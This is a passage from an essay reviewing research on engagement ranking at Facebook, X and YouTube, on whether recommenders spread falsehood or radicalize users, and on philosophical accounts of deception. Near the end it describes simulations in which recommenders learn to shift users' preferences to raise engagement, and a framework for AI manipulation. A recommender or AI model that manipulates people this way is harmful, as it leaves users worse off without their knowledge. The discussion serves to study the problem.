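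Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and said that they tried not to make them but "ultimately 'you use what works.'" A party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own choices, so these accounts are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. But they describe how writers learn from the posts that get the most engagement, which a comparison of two feeds on a single day would miss.

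Facebook's researchers also reported that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts. They traced some of the problem to a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But she wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", referring to the engagement metric.

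As a safeguard, Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so a harmful post could still reach the top of the feed after its score was halved.

### The weight on anger

Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes because choosing one took more effort than tapping "like", which staff took as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. An employee warned that favoring controversial posts might "inadvertently" let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Zuckerberg at one point encouraged users to choose the angry face to show that they disliked something, but the software counted that reaction as a reason to show them more posts like it.

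In 2019 Facebook data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weight of angry reactions that year, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. In 2020 it cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5, and that September it cut anger to zero while raising "love" and "sad" to 2. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook also stopped counting one-character comments in the same round of changes, so the change to the anger weight may not explain all of the improvement. The reporting doesn't give the size of the improvement.

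Reason (2021) objected that the story of the angry emoji ignored the "love" reaction, which had the same weight. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. At five points per reaction, and counting the 63 billion weekly likes, anger would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from these three buttons. This is good evidence against the idea that Facebook ran mainly on anger. But a small share of the total can still decide the order of particular posts if it is concentrated on them, as in the Elm Street example, and Facebook found that angry reactions were concentrated on false and toxic posts.

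Facebook's staff didn't write these posts and mostly couldn't have known which ones were false. The boost that ranking gave them was probably unnoticed selection at first, though at least two employees had seen the risk. Facebook's researchers confirmed the pattern in 2019, and the company's use of the anger weight from then until September 2020 is best graded as knowing retention. The evidence doesn't suggest that anyone chose the weight to spread falsehoods.

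Facebook's explanation was that people exploit any optimization. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. Its spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and correctly pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But the internal researchers had made the narrower claim that the change rewarded angry and misleading posts.

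### Twitter's feed compared with two others

The best public test of whether ranking favors divisive posts is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the 10 newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

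The ranked feed contained more partisan tweets and more hostility toward the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Its tweets also left readers feeling worse about that other side, by 0.17. The results for anger and for what users wanted were as follows, in standard deviations above or below the chronological feed:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
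| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68 percent of those in the chronological feed. The study measured divisive and unwanted posts, but nobody checked whether the tweets were true.

The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the 10 tweets the user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. They were calmer mainly because they left out tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feeds.

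The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. If years of ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets or follow angrier accounts, both feeds would contain those angrier tweets, and the comparison would understate the effect of ranking.

### Newer audits

Recent audits mostly measure political content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's ranked feed with its chronological one and found 14.2 percent more political content in the ranked feed, which would raise the share of political posts from 38 to about 43 percent. The ranked feed also had more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. The rightward tilt appeared for every type of user, so personalization probably doesn't explain it.

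Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions to the right. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the study had 4,965 participants and that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and ranked traditional news outlets lower.

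In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts trained on Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks and more than 280,000 recommendations, TikTok showed the two kinds of account systematically unequal amounts of partisan material.

A political tilt is separate from the three faults, since conservative posts can be civil, accurate and welcome, and a traditional news outlet can be wrong. The tilt also seems to vary between studies. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, an earlier study, found that Twitter boosted tweets from far-left accounts by about 22 percent among far-left participants who followed them. With only 51 such participants, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 43 percent.

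Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, came closer to measuring what users want. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that X's algorithm favored from those accounts tended to express values the user ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, the favored posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

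Replies may explain part of this. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and X gives replies far more weight than likes. A Democrat who keeps arguing with conservative posts may therefore see more of them. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and replies were only 6.8 percent of the engagement they recorded.

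### What about false posts?

Li and Gao address falsehood most directly, though they label posts by the credibility of the linked websites and run their experiments in a simulation of X. Among real tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of the engagement with low-credibility tweets and 46 percent with high-credibility ones. Because X's score adds up the different kinds of engagement, extra likes and reposts can make up for a low-credibility tweet's fewer replies.

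In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. It worked better to scale down a tweet's whole score when its predicted replies and quotes fell below a threshold, regardless of its predicted likes. This moved attention away from low-credibility tweets without reducing total engagement.

Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, because the writer has to read the post and compose an answer. On Facebook, though, comments also boosted Peretti's quiz-like headline about race, and Epstein and colleagues suspect that many replies on X are confrontations. Requiring replies might therefore reduce false posts while increasing divisive ones, so a platform that tried it would need to measure both.

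### Doesn't ranking just give people what they want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that people choose to use it. Twitter's internal A/B tests found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, and Milli and colleagues found that users wanted its tweets slightly more overall. Users also choose some of the hostility, since attacks on their opponents remained when their own ratings determined the feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the formula Twitter published in 2023 also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet".

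The objection fails for political tweets, which users wanted less when the algorithm chose them. A person may reply to a post because it is infuriating and still sincerely prefer not to have seen it. Some of the gap between behavior and survey answers could also come from people claiming nobler tastes than they really have, which is why economists often trust behavior more. Facebook's staff had found a similar conflict by May 2018. According to Gizmodo, an internal presentation that month titled "Is Ranking Good?" reported that ranking increased the time people spent on the site but fostered worse friendships.

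Companies can use both engagement and survey answers to rank posts. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. But survey answers are scarce, so ranking still relies mainly on engagement.

Surveys would do less to limit false posts. A parent who wrongly believes that the Elm Street pool is closing may sincerely say she wants more posts like the one where she read it. Her answer would promote the false post just as her click did, unless someone checked what the council had decided.

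## Do recommenders radicalize users?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *The New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She thought that its recommender, the software that picks which videos to suggest, offered people increasingly extreme videos because such videos kept them watching. If she was right, YouTube could push people toward extremism without anyone at the company intending it.

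Her argument combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

- Unsought exposure: the recommender offers extreme content to people who weren't looking for it.
- Escalation: people who keep following recommendations get increasingly extreme content.
- Persuasion: the recommended content changes what people believe or do.

Whether a recommender suggests extreme videos, whether users watch them, and whether watching them changes users' views are separate questions. Someone might often see extreme videos in the sidebar and never click on one, or watch hundreds without changing her mind.

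Psychologists define radicalization as a change in beliefs, feelings and behavior that increasingly justifies violence between groups. Researchers who study recommenders measure this through proxies such as viewing, commenting and survey answers. They usually label a video by the politics of its channel or audience, without checking whether the video is accurate.

### Does YouTube offer extreme videos to people who didn't look for them?

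*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 281 channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" entertains white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly supports ideas such as a white ethnostate. The study also included 68 media channels for comparison.

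"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" recorded the recommendations YouTube showed alongside a sample of political and media channels between May and July 2019, then simulated a viewer who clicked on recommendations at random. A viewer who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. With video recommendations, the chance was about one in 2,000. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations that led outside the sample, which were more than three-quarters of the total. None of the recommendations from media channels led directly to the Alt-right.

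Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev published a similar audit in 2020. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) says their main finding was that the recommender tended to favor mainstream media over fringe content. But Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) report in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that 16 percent of the recommendation paths in the same audit led from moderate to extreme channels. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a recommender can send most people toward mainstream channels and some toward extreme ones.

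Neither audit gave YouTube a viewing history, so they couldn't show what it recommends to someone based on what they have already watched. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues created such histories with 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate viewers (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, 2023). Each puppet watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum for 30 seconds each, then recorded its homepage and followed a trail of 20 "up next" recommendations.

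The puppets didn't train on any of the 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Such channels still made up 1.2 percent of YouTube's recommendations at the start of the trail and 2.5 percent by the tenth video. About 36 percent of all puppets, and 32 percent of those trained on centrist videos, received at least one such recommendation.

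The 36 percent and 2.5 percent figures describe nearly the same thing, though the first sounds much worse. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2 percent chance of being problematic, about a third of viewers will get at least one. The list is also broad. Besides QAnon and white nationalist channels, it includes categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so some of these recommendations were probably not extreme by most people's standards.

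Studies of real viewers suggest that many find extreme videos without recommendations. In 2021 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published an analysis of the browsing histories of more than 300,000 people. According to Haroon and colleagues, about 32 percent of extreme video views came from recommendations beside another video and 8.5 percent from the homepage. About 60 percent came from elsewhere, such as links on other websites.

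Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined survey answers with browsing data in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022). They found that viewers of extremist channels were largely people who already had strong racial or gender resentment. These viewers often reached the videos through subscriptions and outside links. In an earlier report by the same researchers, 9.2 percent of 915 participants had watched a video from an extreme channel, but less than 1 percent of the recommendations they followed led to one.

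However, subscribing to a channel doesn't rule out the recommender's influence. Someone may have subscribed in 2017 after YouTube suggested the channel to her, and browsing data from 2020 would show only that she went straight to it.

### What changed in 2019?

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender and said this had reduced the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 percent. Nearly all the studies of recommendations described here collected their data in 2019 or later. They can't show whether Tufekci was right in 2018, because outsiders can't rebuild the system she was writing about.

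If changing YouTube's recommender cut viewing of "borderline" content by half or more, as the company reported, the old recommender must have been causing much of that viewing. But YouTube measured the drop itself, using its own definition of "borderline", and outsiders haven't been able to check it.

The figure is also relevant to intent. YouTube didn't make the videos, and its recommender may have begun selecting and promoting them without anyone noticing. By the time the company designed the 2019 changes, it knew about the problem. A former employee has said that the recommender promoted problematic videos because they were engaging, and that the company had rejected earlier internal attempts to fix this. If that is true, YouTube knowingly left the problem in place before 2019.

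### Do recommendations become more extreme over time?

The strongest evidence for escalation comes from comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected 72 million comments by about 6 million people and looked for users who moved from milder channels to the Alt-right. About 12 percent of those who had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017 commented on at least one Alt-right video the next year, compared with roughly 5 percent of those who had commented only on the media channels. About 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on videos from the two milder groups in some earlier year.

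These comments were probably sincere, since the researchers read 900 chosen at random and found only five that criticized the video. So people did move toward the Alt-right, but the comments can't show why. People might have followed recommendations, friends or the news, and Alt-right channels were growing quickly at the time. The researchers also tracked movement in only one direction, so it isn't clear how many people left the Alt-right for milder channels.

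Tests of the recommender itself have found little escalation. Haroon and colleagues scored each video from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right, based on who shared it on Twitter. Along the trail of 20 videos, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing ones. They detected no such movement for more moderate puppets. However, the most right-wing puppets got 37 percent more far-right recommendations by the end of the trail, so the videos became more one-sided without becoming much more extreme.

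Haroon and colleagues changed how they described these results. They wrote in the abstract of their 2022 preprint that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the published abstract a year later, they reported no meaningful increase in extremity but a growing share of problematic channels.

Hosseinmardi's 2021 study of real browsing also found that, on average, people didn't watch more radical content as the months passed or as a session went on. The study didn't show whether YouTube had been recommending more extreme videos and people had been declining them.

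In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots to imitate 125 real YouTube users, most of whom watched a lot of far-right content. For each user, four bots watched the first 60 videos in that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had chosen. The other three each followed a simple rule: pick the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation, or a random homepage recommendation.

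The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person's viewing. The gap was small for people who watched centrist content and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The videos didn't become more extreme as the bots kept following recommendations. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist user's videos, and within about 30 videos the sidebar had almost stopped showing far-right content. The homepage took longer to change, especially for bots with a long far-right history.

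The researchers call the gap between what a person chooses and what YouTube recommends the person's "preference", but the experiment doesn't fully support that label. Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far-right. A bot that chooses at random picks a far-right video 10 percent of the time, while a person who likes such videos picks one 50 percent of the time. The method would attribute the difference to her taste, even if she finds these videos through the sidebar and would watch fewer of them without it. The experiment shows that YouTube's typical recommendation was milder than what these people chose, but not what they would have watched without a recommender.

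### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on persuasion, each with about 2,500 Americans, on a website the researchers built to look like YouTube. People watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some people got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue, and others got slanted lists, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that disagreed.

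The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found none in most comparisons. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives by 0.03 and one group of moderates by 0.05, both to the right. In a fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed about the same, and this also had little effect on their views.

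This is good evidence against large, immediate effects, but the slanted lists changed people's viewing only slightly. They raised the share of videos on a person's own side by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, which is a quarter to a half of one video over four choices. The experiment therefore tested whether an average of 23 minutes of slightly more one-sided viewing changes people's minds about a familiar issue.

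The videos could change opinions on these issues within one session. When the researchers randomly gave moderates a liberal or conservative first video, the two groups' opinions afterward differed by up to two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could detect. So tilting the recommendations made little difference because it didn't change enough of what people watched.

Liu and colleagues chose ordinary policy issues partly because steering people toward white nationalism or vaccine conspiracy theories would have been unethical. They say their results don't rule out effects from years of viewing, or on small groups of easily influenced people, so the evidence is weakest for the people Tufekci worried about most.

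### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

The largest experiments on real feeds took place during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In a separate experiment, they showed some Facebook users less content from like-minded sources. Guess and colleagues and Nyhan and colleagues published the results in 2023, and *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) summarizes them. The changes clearly affected what people saw but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes, offline political behavior or affective polarization, meaning how much they disliked the other party compared with their own.

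Critics later pointed out that Facebook had emergency measures around the election to limit false and inflammatory posts. The ranked feed may therefore have contained fewer of these posts than usual, making it more similar to a chronological feed. If so, the experiment would underestimate the effect of ranking in normal times.

The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests another reason for the null results. Meta's experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues did this too, but they also switched it on for people who had been using the chronological feed, about a quarter of their participants. The effects after seven weeks, in standard deviations, were very different:

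| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching it on had statistically significant effects on every measured outcome except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had none. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that such effects are small by convention but had appeared after only seven weeks.

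The researchers think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. To check this, the researchers compared participants' chronological feeds after the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. If Facebook's users had also spent years following accounts its algorithm had shown them, a few months without it might not change much.

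However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default in ways the survey didn't measure, so they could react differently to the same posts. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

The X experiment is evidence of persuasion, but not clearly of radicalization. People moved in one political direction without becoming more hostile to the other party, and wanting the government to prioritize immigration or inflation isn't extreme.

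Ranking can affect hostility if someone designs it to. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which a browser extension changed people's affective polarization by moving posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down in their X feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems, four of them designed to reduce polarization, in a large field experiment. The researchers found significant effects on three of the ten outcomes they had chosen in advance: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time. They describe the result as reducing polarization without sacrificing engagement.

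These results are compatible with the finding that X's own algorithm didn't affect polarization. A chronological feed also contains hostile posts, so replacing it with a ranked one may change people's exposure to hostility much less than deliberately moving those posts does.

### Why do the findings conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing studies of bots with studies of people. A bot that accepts every recommendation shows what a viewer would see by doing the same, but real people ignore most recommendations. Studies of real people are also limited, because browsing data shows what they clicked on but usually not which recommendations they turned down.

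A small average change can also hide large changes in a few users. Suppose one user in 1,000 becomes more extreme by a full standard deviation and nobody else changes. The average moves by 0.001 standard deviations, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. But YouTube has more than 2 billion users, so this would be about 2 million people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 144 viewing histories with heavy far-right consumption among nearly 25,000, and these came from just 90 people.

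People who already hold resentful views may be the most affected. Chen and colleagues found that many racially resentful people watch a lot of extremist or similar videos, and that YouTube then recommends more such videos to them. The recommender may help these people keep views that they didn't get from it.

Researchers also use "polarization" to mean different things. In a 2018 experiment, people who stopped using Facebook for several weeks had less polarized views on policy afterward, but they didn't clearly dislike the other party any less. Gauthier and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that leaving Facebook reduces polarization, while *The Politics Attention Makes* cites it as failing to produce the expected reduction.

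The hardest problem is that nobody can observe a world without recommenders. Any baseline, including Twitter's chronological feed, contains work by creators who have already adapted to ranking. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that many channels now devoted to Alt-right content had started with other subjects. One of the most popular began mostly with videos about exercise and video games and gradually moved into politics. If recommendations rewarded that change, the recommender affected everyone who saw the channel, including people who found it through a friend.

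*Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube, concluded that the recommender can help lead users to problematic content, but that limited access to YouTube's data restricted what researchers could learn. YouTube could answer some of the remaining questions itself if it has kept a group of users on an old version of the recommender for a long time.

### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

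The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a more general argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Software that maximizes clicks over a long period can do so by learning what people like or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable, in which case the software would get more clicks by making people more extreme, even if it had no representation of politics or persuasion.

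In an invented example, a reader clicks on half of the local news stories a website shows her and 40 percent of the angry political ones. Each political story she sees makes her 2 percentage points more likely to click on the next, until she clicks on 80 percent of them. Software that maximizes the next click will always show her local news, and gets 50 clicks from 100 stories. Software that shows her only political stories gets fewer clicks at first but about 76 from 100 stories, because it has changed what she wants.

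An A/B test would favor the second system, the one that changes the reader, only if the test ran long enough. The political stories fall behind at first and catch up after 11 stories, so a test that ended before then would favor the local news. Companies often run longer tests to catch harmful slow effects, but if the metric is still clicks, a longer test can favor the system that causes them.

In a 2020 simulation, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike trained recommenders only to predict the next click of users whose interests changed in response to what they saw. When they added an outer loop that trained several recommenders side by side and repeatedly copied the best performers, the recommenders changed their users more. The loop rewarded recommenders whose users had become easier to predict, although nobody had programmed that as a goal. A company that runs many A/B tests and keeps the winners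 has a similar outer loop.

In 2022, Carroll, Russell and colleagues simulated recommenders that planned ahead to maximize long-term engagement. These recommenders also shifted the simulated users' preferences. The researchers estimated how preferences would have changed under a recommender they considered safe, and penalized the software for departing from that estimate. This reduced the manipulation while still producing engagement. But someone has to decide which preference changes are acceptable, since people's tastes change no matter what they watch.

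Both results depend on the researchers' rules for how simulated users change, so they show that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates on YouTube or X. The experiment on X comes closest to testing it on a deployed system. X's algorithm changed whom people followed, and the change lasted after they stopped using the ranked feed. But the researchers didn't measure whether these people became easier to predict, or whether the change helped the algorithm meet its objective.

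Some evidence fits Russell's idea that extreme audiences are valuable. In 2018, Alt-right channels received nearly one comment for every five views, a higher rate than any other group Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied. But this may only be because extreme channels attract people who already like to argue. To test Russell's claim properly, a company would have to compare new users who get a ranked feed with new users who don't, and check over several years whether the first group's choices become more predictable.

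### What is established?

Since 2019, YouTube has recommended extreme channels to people who have never watched them, but only rarely, at a rate of a few percent or less in the audits. Such recommendations were probably more common before 2019. The main evidence for this is YouTube's own claim that its changes greatly reduced them.

Evidence since 2019 suggests that recommenders do not generally lead users to more extreme content. Some people do move from milder to more extreme channels, but researchers who followed YouTube's recommendations found that the recommended videos became barely more extreme, if at all. Whether YouTube's earlier recommender led people to more extreme content is unknown and may remain so.

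The evidence on persuasion is the most mixed. In experiments, users' opinions changed little after half an hour of slightly slanted recommendations, or after weeks or months with a familiar algorithm switched off. But X's algorithm shifted some users' opinions when they first started using it, and researchers have changed people's hostility toward the other party by reordering their feeds. None of these experiments shows a recommender turning ordinary users into extremists, but all were too short and too small to rule out that this happens to a few.

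## Can content deceive if nobody meant it to?

In many of the cases so far, people formed false beliefs that nobody intended them to have. Philosophers disagree about whether this is deception. The dispute is partly about the meaning of the word, but it also affects who is to blame.

### Deceiving on purpose

On the traditional account, you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to believe something false. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception in roughly this way and distinguishes it from misleading people.

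The best reason for requiring intent is that it separates deception from honest mistakes. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of telling his son that some keys were on his desk, because he mistakenly believed they were. Mele thinks this counts as deceiving in one dictionary sense, but in that sense every wrong weather forecast also deceives the people who believe it.

A person can intend something without wanting it. A man who bombs a bus to kill his wife may not want the other passengers to die, but he knows that they will and goes ahead anyway. Philosophers say that he intends their deaths "obliquely". An editor is in a similar position if she learns that the headline "Council moves to close Elm Street pool" is misleading parents and keeps it for the clicks. If oblique intention is enough, the traditional account covers content that someone knowingly allows to mislead, as well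 as content meant to mislead. It leaves out only misleading content that was selected without anyone noticing the problem.

One objection is that the account rewards ignorance. A newspaper that never asks readers what they took from a headline won't learn that it misled them, so it can't deceive them in this sense. Defenders can reply that the newspaper may still be negligent, just as a driver who kills someone while looking at his phone is to blame even though he isn't a murderer.

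### Deceiving by function

The traditional account leaves out plants and most animals. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) gives the example of *Ophrys* orchids, which resemble female bees. Male bees try to mate with the flowers and end up spreading their pollen. The orchid has no intentions, but it is natural to say that it deceives the bees.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, had already proposed a definition that covers both orchids and people. Something is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Orchids that look like bees exist because earlier orchids that fooled more bees left more offspring.

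This definition also excludes honest mistakes. Capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator. A monkey that calls because it mistakenly thinks a predator is near misinforms the others, but this isn't deception, since monkeys have these calls because the calls were accurate often enough to be useful. Artiga and Paternotte do count it as deception when low-ranking monkeys give the call with no predator around, which distracts dominant monkeys from food.

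A headline can acquire a function by winning an A/B test. Suppose "Council moves to close Elm Street pool" won because parents clicked on it thinking the pool was closing. Their misunderstanding explains why the newspaper kept the headline, so on the functional account it deceives readers, even if the editor believed it was accurate. If it won because of its strong verb, the false beliefs are a side effect. The newspaper can't tell from clicks alone whether the headline is deceptive.

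People can profit from a false impression without knowing it. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the belladonna plant to widen their pupils because people found wide pupils beautiful. One plausible explanation is that pupils widen during sexual arousal, so the extract made a woman seem attracted to whoever was looking at her. The women knew that the extract worked but not why, just as an editor can see from an A/B test that a headline works without knowing why.

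Oddly, the functional account implies that people who saw the headline during the test weren't deceived, because the newspaper hadn't yet kept it for any reason. People who read the same words an hour later and formed the same false belief were deceived. Artiga and Paternotte accept something similar for animals. They call it a collective error when a sudden mutation makes some animals misuse a signal, because the signal's misleading effect doesn't explain how it spread. They could add that the traditional account also depends on history, since the same sentence can be a mistake or a lie depending on who says it.

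### How much does a headline misinform?

In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way to measure misinformation. The information that a message carries about a possible state of the world is

information = log₂(probability after the message / probability before it)

A message misinforms if it makes something false seem more likely to the receiver, or the truth seem less likely. Skyrms calls this deception if it happens systematically, benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

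Suppose a reader knows only that the council met last night. These are the probabilities she gives to what it did, before and after seeing one of two headlines:

| What the council did | Before | After "Council votes on Elm Street pool" | After "Council moves to close Elm Street pool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the pool | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Voted to study its future (true) | 15% | 75% | 20% |
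| Voted to close it | 5% | 25% | 80% |

"Moves to close" makes the false possibility 16 times as likely, which is 4 bits of misinformation, even though it also makes the truth slightly more likely. But the vague headline carries about 2.3 bits of misinformation by the same measure. It seems wrong to call that headline misleading, because it has only ruled out the possibility that nothing happened, and the reader still thinks a study is three times as likely as a closure.

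Fallis and Lewis argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that Skyrms's measure counts some signals as misleading when they aren't. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) respond to this kind of problem by requiring the receiver to represent something false, and they distinguish hiding the truth from deceiving. A reader who puts the chance of closure at 80 percent probably believes something false, while one who puts it at 25 percent is just poorly informed.

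The two pairs of philosophers also disagree about whether the sender has to benefit. Fallis and Lewis think so, because a benefit reinforces the misleading signal, so the signal is no accident. Artiga and Paternotte disagree, partly because people tell white lies that help others but harm themselves. The disagreement matters when a shop exaggerates how warm a coat is and then loses money on refunds. If the exaggeration won a test of first-week sales because customers believed it, it is deceptive under Artiga and Paternotte's definition. For Fallis and Lewis, that depends on whether winning the test counts as a benefit.

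Readers may also learn to discount a misleading headline. If three of every four "moves to close" headlines in a newspaper describe a study and the fourth describes a real closure, a regular reader will learn to put the chance of closure at 25 percent and be right on average. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a signal is still deceptive once its receivers have adjusted to it. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, consider a similar puzzle about mimicry, where the receiver learns only that it has met either the real thing or a mimic. They argue that the receiver is still misled, and offer a new theory of what signals mean to explain how. The puzzle is less pressing for a newspaper, because some of its readers are always new and haven't learned to adjust.

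### Manipulating through carelessness

The philosopher Michael Klenk focuses on manipulation, which can happen without a false belief. He argues that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a way of influencing people because it works, without caring whether it shows people good reasons to act. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes Marcia Baron's similar view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how she achieves it.

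A newspaper that picks headlines purely by clicks fits this description well. But a health agency may also test several warnings and keep the one that persuades the most smokers to quit. Carroll and colleagues note that graphic smoking warnings don't clearly seem manipulative, even though they tell smokers nothing new. A defender of the carelessness account could reply that the agency isn't careless if it would drop a warning that left smokers with false beliefs. As evidence of this, outsiders could check whether the agency ever asked smokers what they had understood.

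In *Invisible Influence*, Susser defines manipulation differently, as hidden influence on someone's decisions. He argues that people stop noticing the technology they use every day, so it can easily influence them without their knowledge. He wants a strict duty of care for those who design and manage such influence, a remedy that would also suit the carelessness account.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition. They separate four questions about a system that influences people:

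- Incentive: does influencing people in this way improve the system's score?
- Intent: does the system behave as if it is planning how its actions will affect its objective?
- Covertness: how unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want?
- Harm: does the influence leave people worse off?

A definition of manipulation has problems whether or not it includes intent. Researchers don't agree on how to measure a system's intent. But if the definition leaves intent out, a system that hit on a harmful trick once while trying options at random would count as manipulative, even though that seems more like an accident. Bandit algorithms that choose headlines routinely try options at random.

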